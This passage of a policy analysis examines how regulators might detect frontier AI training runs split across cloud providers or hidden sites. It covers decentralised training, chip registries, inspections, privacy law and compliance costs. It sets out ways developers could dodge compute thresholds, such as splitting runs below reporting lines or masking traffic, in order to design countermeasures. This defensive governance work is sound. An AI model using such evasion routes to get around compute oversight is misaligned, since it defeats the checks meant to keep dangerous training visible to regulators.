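T is the time in years, and the three growth rates are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, training efficiency and spending. If these rates are high, a developer who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake one who started earlier. Recent yearly growth factors are 1.37 for hardware, 3 for efficiency and 3.5 for spending, which give a limit of about four and a half months.

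The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. Rahman assumes that under such an agreement hardware would improve by 6% a year, efficiency would improve by 50% and spending would grow by 3%, which raises the limit to about two years. Strict rules would therefore give a hidden developer more time. Two years is still less than the three years Seferis and Fist aim for, but the margin is much smaller than at today's pace.

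### When the parts hardly communicate

Seferis and Fist conceded that their method would fail if the parts of a parallel run needed almost no communication. They thought this unlikely for frontier models because even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a lot of data to detect, the exchanges would happen at regular intervals, and experiments with low-communication training at the time were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs.

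Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are less optimistic. They call training "distributed" if one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" if a community supplies the chips and nobody is in charge. Newer training methods help both kinds by exchanging updates much less often, in some cases cutting traffic by a factor of 500. Kryś and colleagues think these methods make it much easier to split a run among cloud providers working in parallel. A provider might notice how much data is sent and to which addresses, but they expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information. They also think developers could probably mask the regular pattern of the traffic.

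They also complained that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to keep up. The US rule of November 2026 addresses this only partly, because it gives foreign data centres a reason to look for owners in certain countries but no reason to add up a customer's compute across providers. Algorithm 2 is consistent with the view of Kryś and colleagues that shared records are needed.

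Kryś and colleagues refer readers to that method for concrete proposals, and say they are unsure how likely anyone is to try to split a training run across providers.

Other critics reject the whole approach. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, argued that people can see exactly how to avoid a customer check with a fixed compute threshold. This criticism is fair if each provider applies the threshold separately, but much less so if the threshold applies to a customer's total across providers. Ansari cites a broader objection from Mueller, who describes AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require control over all computing. A monitor doesn't need that much control as long as large runs take far more chips than ordinary users have, but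 Ansari warns that this could change within a decade.

Public projects show how far training over the internet has come. The compute figures in this table are six times the parameters times the tokens, and the last column compares them with Grok 4's. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs and gives the figures for the two older ones. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B.

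| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 8,000 times smaller |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,700 times smaller |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,000 times smaller |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 19,000 times smaller |

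The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant-72B's record, citing a 107-billion-parameter model it trained in July 2025. That model has more parameters, but the size of a run also depends on the number of training tokens.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre in 2023. The run also cut communication by a factor of more than 4,000, several times the reduction that Seferis and Fist thought would still be easy to detect. This weakens their first reason for optimism, though nobody has shown that the same reduction works for frontier models.

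An algorithm that starts from one customer would also miss these projects. Pluralis-8B had 330 contributors over 40 days, so the average share was at most about 55 H100-hours. No provider would notice a job of that size, and no single customer's jobs would add up to the run. The developers announced these runs, so a regulator could read about them, but it could not have found them in usage records.

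Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, a public run would pass 10^25 FLOP around the spring of 2027. Catching up with the frontier would take much longer. Epoch AI thinks larger runs are technically feasible but doubts that such projects can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins and at its peak had enough computing power for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

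Companies that own several data centres are much closer to the frontier than volunteer projects. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across more than one site. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. A run divided among four cloud companies would fall between these cases and the volunteer projects, since large providers have much faster connections than home users but don't share a private network.

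Such examples also show that traffic between sites isn't evidence of evasion. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes researchers in Wisconsin who divide AI training into small jobs and run them on academic computers across the United States, because they can't get exclusive use of a large machine. In a provider's records, their work might look much like compute structuring.

### Evidence from outside the providers

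A developer could also avoid cloud providers and spread its own chips over many small sites. In a simulation, Rahman found that developers could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds using sites below the proposed registration limits, though the cost rises steeply with scale. The simulation extrapolates far beyond published experiments, so the exact costs are uncertain.

Rahman recommends several countermeasures and rates most of them by judgement, not by testing. The last column shows what each would add to providers' reports:

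| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | What it would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registering clusters by speed and memory | Medium | Medium | A list of clusters that nobody rents out |
| Tracking chips and checking their location | High | Medium | The whereabouts of chips missing from the reports |
| Financial records | Not rated | Not rated | Who paid for the chips or the rental |
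| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | The purpose of a job and the people behind it |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Logs, disks and network connections at a site |

The treaty that Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, proposed in 2025 would require registration of clusters faster than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also covering clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because each site has to hold the whole model unless the developer splits it between sites, which reduces efficiency. According to MIRI, the new limit would force a hidden developer to use about five times as many sites. The blog post says this would nearly double the cost, while Rahman's later paper puts the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

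Rahman considers the burden on others small, since a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, but it may be larger for universities. A laboratory with three servers, each holding eight 80-gigabyte A100s, has 1,920 gigabytes and would have to register, although its speed is less than half the limit. In return, a regulator would know about many clusters that never appear in a cloud company's records.

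A chip registry would go further by recording each chip's owner, when it changes hands and when it is scrapped. A regulator could then subtract the chips in providers' reports from those in the registry and ask the owners about the rest. Splitting a run across many sites makes training less efficient, so the run needs more chips, and a larger number is harder to keep out of a registry. Under MIRI's treaty, governments would begin by locating a very large share of existing chips.

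Timing a chip's replies could also show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres. A related proposal would give chips licences that expire unless the authorities renew them. Current chips don't have these features, and manufacturers can't add them later to chips that lack suitable firmware, so the hardware now in use would remain a gap in monitoring for years.

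Financial records are useful in both situations. Buying hardware for a large hidden network costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is hard for a private company to conceal. Rental payments are smaller. At $2 an hour, the developer in the four-provider example would pay each company about $5 million, which would not stand out. But if four apparently unrelated customers paid from the same bank account, an investigator would have the link that was missing from the customer files.

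Whistleblower programmes work best against operations with many employees. A network of hidden sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman wants rewards for reporting unauthorised training runs, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Such rewards would help less against a run on rented chips, because the providers' technicians wouldn't know that anything was wrong and the only likely informants are the developer's own staff.

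Inspectors can follow up leads from the other sources. The United States and Russia carried out up to 18 inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities, often at short notice, and MIRI proposes similar visits to suspected training sites. Evidence found at one site could help inspectors find the others. Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time, because some training methods allow a run to continue after it loses one site. At a cloud provider, an inspector could instead ask for a particular customer's logs and network records, which would be far less disruptive.

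He advises against limiting internet speeds, which would burden everyone, and against relying on internet companies to recognise training traffic. Most traffic is encrypted, and a training run can send an ordinary amount of data.

### Records in different countries

Even if every provider kept perfect records, no organisation would be entitled to collect them all. Suppose the four providers are in Virginia, Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Mumbai, and the developer is an Indian company with no ties to the countries on the US list. Neither the US rules nor the AI Act would require any of the four to report the customer, and the developer would have to notify the European Commission only if the model reached the European market. A government could use its ordinary legal powers to get records from a provider in its territory, but it would first need a reason to suspect the customer, and a job of 3.6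 × 10^24 FLOP would not be reason enough.

Seferis and Fist see this as the main obstacle to sharing reports. They think the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure and an international regulator, which could use customer codes instead of names. MIRI's treaty would create a similar body, a coalition led by the United States and China that monitors registered clusters. Neither body would see a provider in a country that stayed out.

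Banking offers a less ambitious model. National financial intelligence units hold the reports from their own banks and exchange information through a network called the Egmont Group, so no central office needs every record. Compute authorities could likewise collect reports from the providers in their own countries, and ask each other about a customer only when that customer's total compute use in one country passed a certain level.

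That level determines how much the system can find. If it were 10^24 FLOP, or about 700,000 H100-hours, all four authorities in the example would ask about the Indian company. A run of 10^25 FLOP could then escape detection only if the developer spread it over more than ten countries. But with providers like the one in the invented aggregate report, each authority would also ask about nine or ten other customers per provider every quarter, most of whom had done nothing they were legally required to declare. Authorities could compare coded customer lists without revealing the names that don't match, but they would still need to agree on the codes and on who may see a match.

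## The costs to privacy and to budgets

A system that pools customer records to find a training run that has been split up also collects information about many customers who have no such run to report. Even a customer's name and chip-hours can reveal a lot about them. Checking the records also costs money.

### What usage records reveal

Suppose a start-up has rented 200,000 H100-hours a month for a year and then books 3 million for March. Without seeing the company's code or data, anyone who sees the booking can guess that it will train a much larger model in the spring and perhaps release it by the summer. If each H100-hour costs $2, they also know that the company is about to spend $6 million. Competitors would pay for that information.

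The US proposal of January 2024 would have collected much more information. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), a report on a foreign customer's training run would have included the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. Hackers would have reason to steal a government file showing which AI developers had weak security.

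University logs are more personal, because they link each job to a user and the name the user gave it. A job named "dementia-scan-v3" reveals that a group is working on a diagnostic tool, perhaps months before the group wants anyone to know, even though the log contains no patient data. Identity checks add birth dates and nationalities.

Rahman and Tajdari call the nine built-in counters in their classifier "privacy-preserving" because reading them gives no access to a model's weights, training data or settings. "Content-blind" would be more accurate. A provider would collect the readings to find out what a customer is doing and store them with the customer's account, so they would expose both the customer's activity and identity. The readings can also reveal something about the model. In the MIT competition, a classifier using similar readings could usually identify the type of neural network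 a job was training. Rahman and Tajdari themselves cite research that recovered a network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables.

Monitoring could also influence what academics study. A researcher who tests how people might misuse AI models may avoid a machine whose logs go to a regulator. If nationality counts as a risk sign, a Chinese doctoral student could face questions about a computing job that a Canadian could run without comment. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires respect for academic freedom but doesn't specify which log fields an auditor should read. A practical safeguard is to give the auditor project codes and chip-hours, and let a university committee link the codes to names only when a large project remains unexplained.

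### What the law lets a provider disclose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people. A user name in a job log and the birth date of a company's owner are personal data, but a company's chip-hours usually aren't. Under Article 5, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires.

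The organisation also needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so a European duty to report large customers would qualify but an American one would not. A data centre operator in Paris answering American questions about a customer's owners would need another ground, such as its own legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against the owners' rights. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although the regulation may allow the transfer on other grounds.

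The limits are looser for business secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place laws that require companies to give information to public authorities, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain under the Act confidential.

In the United States, the main limit comes from the Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986. It bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving customer records to a government body, with exceptions that include customer consent, emergencies and legal process. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, means of payment, and length and type of service. For other usage records, investigators generally need a warrant or a court order, and to get the order they must present specific facts showing reasonable grounds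 to believe that the records matter to a criminal investigation. Records of chip-hours could arguably fall into either group. A routine monthly report on every large customer would not be based on such facts.

A campus cluster that serves only the university's own members probably isn't a service to the public, so this ban may not apply to it. The US Constitution gives customers less protection than the statute. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no Fourth Amendment interest in the records their bank keeps about them. It made an exception for mobile-phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), because those reveal so much about a person's life. Courts could treat detailed telemetry like either kind of record.

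Contracts also limit disclosure. A typical cloud agreement lets the provider disclose confidential information when the law compels it, as with a subpoena, but not when a regulator asks informally. Providers would probably need new contract terms to exchange customer information voluntarily.

### The dispute over customer checks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, set out the main objections to the January 2024 proposal in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). ("IaaS", infrastructure as a service, means renting out computers over the internet.) ITIF doubted that routine reports to the government would fit any of ECPA's exceptions. It also expected the European Union to act against the identity checks. The EU's Court of Justice had already struck down one agreement on transatlantic data transfers, and European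 regulators were examining American cloud companies because the US government might be able to access their data.

The proposal covered only foreign customers, but ITIF pointed out that a foreign customer could claim to be American. To prevent this, the provider would have to ask Americans for proof of identity too. The scanned documents would attract hackers, and the people the government most wanted to find would use stolen or false identities. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* makes a similar objection about stored customer data and adds that governments would order providers to hand it over.

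ITIF also considered bank reporting a poor model for cloud companies. Banks can see what a transaction is, so their reports contain more useful information than a cloud company's would. US law also protects banks, but not cloud companies, from liability for reporting customers. Any classifier produces some false alarms, and a wrongly reported customer might sue.

Supporters of monitoring reply that it can be much narrower. Heim and colleagues would use non-confidential information about the few customers working at the frontier of AI. Allison and Triolo note that US officials could describe their rules as applying at first to a handful of foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. They add that most important developers in Europe and other allied countries had already agreed to share information about training voluntarily.

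That reply works for the reports on training runs but not for the identity checks, which the proposal required for every foreign customer, including one renting a single small server. Egan and Heim's version avoids most of ITIF's objection because it applies only to customers above a high compute threshold, and a company about to spend $10 million on chips already expects to prove who it is.

The conflict with ECPA is also easier to resolve for large customers. A provider can make consent to reporting a condition of any rental above a certain size, or Congress can add an exception to the Act. Consent works less well in Europe because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an employee who must agree before using the company's cluster doesn't have much choice.

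The political objection is harder to answer. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts told President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would only confirm that the developer had reported. This plan would send much less information out of the developer's country, but the cloud company would still have to recognise a large training run to know that the developer had to report it.

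### Ways to reveal less

The designs below differ in how much the regulator learns and, as a result, in what it may miss. A monitor can combine several.

| Design | What the regulator receives | Who can identify the customer | What becomes harder to detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting only above a line | Names and chip-hours of large customers | Provider and regulator | Runs divided into parts below the line |
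| Coded identifiers | Chip-hours under a code shared by all providers | Provider and whoever can reverse the codes | Little, unless subsidiaries have separate codes |
| Short retention | Recent records | Provider, until it deletes them | Long runs, and runs that come under suspicion later |
| Cryptographic matching | Customers who appear on more than one provider's list | Each provider, for its own customers | Customers with a different legal identity at each provider |
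| Noise added to figures | Slightly inaccurate chip-hours | Provider | Runs spread over many small figures |
| Trusted third party | Answers to particular questions | Provider and third party | Anything the regulator doesn't ask about |
| Developer reports, cloud confirms | The developer's report and a confirmation | Provider and the developer's government | False details in the report |

A reporting threshold protects the privacy of the most people for the least effort. The invented provider with 2,000 customers would identify four of them at a threshold of 2 million H100-hours a quarter, and eight at 1 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also limits verification to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. It warns that verification without such limits could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate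 power in whoever runs it.

Codes protect customers only if they are hard to reverse. If a provider made each code by scrambling a company's public identification number with a standard formula, the regulator could apply the same formula to every company in the register and look for matches. A code that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the regulator doesn't hold the key. Even then, the largest customers may be recognisable, as Microsoft was in CoreWeave's accounts. Codes therefore better protect medium-sized customers, who are also the least likely to interest a regulator.

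The Commerce Department (2024) wanted providers to keep records of identity checks for two years. Not all usage records need to be kept that long, but if a provider deleted all of them after 30 days, an auditor who arrived at the end of a 102-day run would find records of less than a third of its chip-hours. A better arrangement is to delete second-by-second telemetry after a few weeks and keep monthly totals of chip-hours for two years. The auditor could still measure the size of an old run, but would have less evidence of whether it was training.

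Cryptographic matching lets two providers find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. One method works like this:

1. Provider A converts each customer's code x into a number h(x), raises it to a secret power a, and sends the results to Provider B.
2. Provider B raises A's numbers to its own secret power b. It also treats its own list in the same way and sends the results to A, which raises them to the power a.
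3. A customer on both lists now has the same number on each, because h(x)^(ab) = h(x)^(ba). The other numbers look random.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes the powers impractical to undo. More elaborate versions also add up the matching customers' chip-hours without revealing each customer's amount. The parties still have to agree on who sees the result, since two competitors may not want to tell each other which customers they share. An auditor also has to check the lists, because otherwise one provider could add names to find out whether they are the other's customers.

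A trusted third party is simpler because it can collect the full lists and do the matching itself. But it also becomes the obvious target for hackers and government orders. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and the same rule could apply to opening a customer's file.

### A worked example of noise

A provider can add a random amount to each reported figure instead of hiding names. Suppose it wants to hide any one customer's use of up to 15,000 H100-hours. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical approach, measures the protection with a number called ε. At ε = 1, any published figure is at most about 2.7 times as likely with the customer's hours as without them. The usual method then adds or subtracts less than 45,000 hours 95% of the time.

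That noise hides a customer with 10,000 hours, since the provider might report the figure as minus 20,000 or plus 40,000. A customer with 5 million hours still stands out, and the provider's total of 30 million hours hardly changes.

The noise does more damage when a monitor has to add up small pieces. The table shows what happens to a training run of 1 million H100-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, if each provider adds its own noise to the customer's figure:

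| Providers | Hours at each | 95% range for the sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 million ± 45,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 million ± 130,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million ± 420,000 |

If a customer's compute is split across 100 providers, the monitor can still see that the customer used a lot, but only if it already knows which figures belong together, because it can't pick out any of the pieces on its own. Providers also have to limit how often they answer. If a provider publishes the same figure every week with fresh noise, anyone can average the results and get close to the true number.

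### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a job from the company that owns the machine, so the company's staff can't read the data or the model. The processor keeps the job in a protected area and encrypts any data that leaves it. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer requests a digital fingerprint of the software loaded on the processor, which the processor signs with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the fingerprint matches the one the customer expects, the customer sends the data and the key to unlock it.

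This gives customers security, but it also removes some of the provider's evidence. The provider can no longer examine a job's code or memory, even with a court order. It may also lose access to the chip's internal counters, because a manufacturer may switch them off to stop them from leaking information about the job. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's would then have little data to use. The provider would still know how many chips the customer used and for how long, how much power the racks drew, and how much data passed between machines. Seferis and Fist's rule with three limits needs only this kind of information, so it would still work.

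Signed fingerprints could also give a regulator better evidence than telemetry. Suppose an independent laboratory reviews a training program and confirms that it counts parameters and tokens correctly. The customer runs that program in the protected area, and the chip signs a statement that it trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The regulator can calculate the training compute from these two numbers without seeing the customer's code or data. The statement covers only the jobs the customer chose to run this way, so the regulator must still compare it with the total chip-hours.

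Baker and colleagues think chip-based methods like this could eventually offer the greatest transparency, but they list unsolved technical problems. Rival states may also not trust each other's chip suppliers, and some existing chips might need replacing. They also discuss alternatives such as devices that intercept traffic between chips to check whether it matches the declared job, and a small, physically secured cluster that repeats parts of a job to see whether the results agree. Both could work with chips already in use. They would give an inspector less information than unrestricted access to the customer's files, but somebody would have to build, install and guard the equipment.

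### The cost of collecting data

Reading a GPU's built-in counters costs almost nothing, and the readings take up little space. At four bytes per reading, nine counters read once a second on 4,096 GPUs produce about 13 gigabytes a day. A 70-day run produces less than a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

Detailed profiling is far more expensive. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, another monitoring method, adds 1,200–5,300% to a job's running time because it relies on a tool Nvidia designed for finding faults in software. A one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. Profiling an entire run of 6.9 million H100-hours, at $2 an hour, would raise its cost from $14 million to between $180 million and $740 million.

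Nobody would do that, but short samples might be affordable. If a provider profiled one minute's worth of work each day, the job would lose another 12 to 53 minutes a day, or 0.8% to 3.7% of its time. That would cost about $110,000 to $510,000 for the same run, which makes sense for a single job under serious suspicion but not for routine checks of every customer.

### What the Commerce Department expected checks to cost

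The Commerce Department estimated that its January 2024 proposal would cost US providers between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. The low figure is based on 25 cloud providers. The high figure also includes all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, although the department acknowledged that most of them probably don't sell cloud computing.

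The costs for each firm are more informative. They use an operations manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157, including overheads:

| Task | Low estimate per firm | High estimate per firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning about the rule (once) | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Setting up a customer identification programme (once) | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Checking new foreign customers (yearly) | $3,894 | $38,940 |
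| Updating the programme (yearly) | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying compliance (yearly) | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Educating foreign resellers (once, if the firm has any) | $15,730 | $15,730 |
| Processing reports on resellers and foreign customers (yearly, if needed) | $4,084 | $11,000 |

A firm with no foreign resellers or reports to process would pay between about $22,000 and $93,000 in the first year. In both columns, updating the programme costs slightly more than checking customers, which means much of the expense goes to maintaining procedures rather than identifying customers.

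The department assumed that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost about $39. This is plausible for a company in a public register with a few well-known owners, but it seems very optimistic for the chain of companies in the Malaysian example, which ends with a retailer in Shenzhen. ITIF warned that staff would have to examine documents in many languages by hand. The department also assumed that each firm would open at most 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, which is probably far too low for the largest clouds. At $39 each, checking 100,000 accounts would cost $3.9 million.

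It allowed another 20 minutes to report a training run. That might be enough if the provider already had all the details, but Allison and Triolo expected providers to need new procedures to learn about a customer's model, safety tests and security breaches, and to rely on the customer for much of this information. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would keep the cost down, but the provider's report would offer little independent evidence.

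There seems to be no public cost estimate for the November 2026 rule, though companies may still supply figures in their comments to BIS. Katten advises suppliers, operators and companies that finance data centres to review their customer relationships. If a data centre spent ten hours tracing the owners of each of its 40 tenants, the work would cost about $47,000 at the 2024 rate. Delays could easily cost more than this paperwork. If unanswered questions held up a shipment of 1,000 H100s for a month, the data centre would lose up to $1.4 million in rent at $2 per chip per hour.

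### Following up flags and losing customers

The department's cost table and the near-zero cost of telemetry both leave out the time spent following up a classifier's false alarms. If an operations manager spent ten hours on each one, the 306 false alarms in the earlier example would cost about $361,000, and the three left after first filtering by size would cost about $3,500.

Lost business could be much more expensive. According to Allison and Triolo, three American companies had about two-thirds of the roughly $180 billion world market for cloud infrastructure in 2024. If identity checks on every foreign customer drove away 1% of that business, the companies would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue a year, seven times the department's highest estimate of the administrative cost. Nobody knows whether the actual loss would be closer to zero or 1%. ITIF had an interest in predicting a large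 loss because it was arguing against the rule, but a fairly small one would also have supported its argument.

These losses fall on American companies, but the world as a whole loses less because other providers gain the customers. The more serious problem for a monitor is that it may no longer see what those customers do. Heim and colleagues therefore thought their scheme depended on many countries adopting it. They also recognised that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. Limiting the checks to very large customers would reduce the loss, since few other companies can supply thousands of advanced chips at short notice.

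### Why small providers and universities pay more

Most compliance costs don't depend on how many chips a company has. By the department's figures, a firm with 100 new foreign customers a year pays about $22,000 in the first year, or $217 per customer. A firm with 10,000 would pay only about $44 per customer, even using the department's high estimates for updates and certification. The smaller firm also has less revenue to cover the cost. If it takes in $1 million a year, compliance takes about 2% of its revenue, compared with a negligible share for a company that takes in $1 billion.

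The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks especially burdensome for small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. The Commerce Department considered exempting small providers but rejected the idea because malicious customers could then use them to attack the wider network. That concern makes sense for hacking, which may take only one rented server, but it is weaker for large training runs, which need far more chips than most small providers have. A provider with 200 H100s would need nearly four years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so a rule aimed only at training could exempt it without losing much oversight, as long as someone checked for runs split across several such providers.

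Small firms could also share the work of identifying customers. The department's proposal let a provider adopt another's identification programme or apply for an exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) studied a consortium through which several providers might qualify for that exemption together. A shared service could check a customer once and give the result to every member, which would save money and make a common customer code easier to introduce, but it would also put more identity documents in one place.

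Universities face the same problem with smaller staffs. If a member of the research computing office spent half a day a week on audits, the time would cost about $25,000 a year at the department's rate, enough to pay for more than 12,000 H100-hours at $2 each. A department with two servers could not spread that expense over thousands of chips, as a national centre could. Most campuses have so few chips that a yearly inventory of GPUs should be enough.

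### A staged procedure

A monitor can reduce the loss of privacy and the expense by asking for sensitive information only when simpler records leave a question unanswered. This table applies the idea to the invented provider with 2,000 customers and 30 million H100-hours in a quarter. The staff hours are assumptions, and the hourly rates come from the Commerce Department.

| Stage | Customers | What somebody examines | Staff cost per quarter |
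| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | 2,000 | Chip-hours and chip type | Almost nothing |
| Classification | 10 | Ownership, declared use and built-in counters | $11,800 for 100 hours |
| Inspection | 3 | Job logs, checkpoint files and perhaps a short profile | $18,900 for 120 manager hours and 30 lawyer hours |

The provider first uses only its billing records to find every customer with at least 700,000 H100-hours, which is about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The other 1,990 customers don't have to answer any questions, and the provider doesn't have to store telemetry for them.

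The provider then asks the ten largest customers who owns them and what they used the chips for. Those who say they trained a model give its parameter count and number of training tokens. The provider compares their answers with the chip-hours and the classifier's results. It can accept a customer's certification, as i2Coalition wanted, but only if the figures are consistent with it. At this point, the provider tells the regulator how many customers it checked and how many remain unexplained, but not their names.

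Suppose three customers remain. The regulator then asks for their names and records through whatever legal process applies. It can show a court a specific discrepancy, such as 3 million hours of supposed inference that look like training, rather than a general wish to see who uses a lot of compute. The leader of a university project could answer the first questions before the regulator learns any student's name.

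The whole procedure costs about $31,000 a quarter, or 0.05% of the provider's $60 million in sales at $2 an hour. Checking all 2,000 customers for ten hours each would cost nearly $2.4 million and reveal far more about people who had done nothing of interest.

The procedure keeps costs low by ignoring small customers, so it would miss a dangerous model that somebody fine-tuned with 70,000 H100-hours. It would also miss a run of 10^25 FLOP divided equally among twelve providers, since each share would be about 580,000 H100-hours. Comparing coded totals between providers could find that run, but it would mean sharing information about more customers. A slow run could escape notice by staying below the threshold every quarter, unless the provider also kept a twelve-month total. If a customer's false explanation matched both its chip-hours and its telemetry, the provider would close the case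 without anyone checking the logs.
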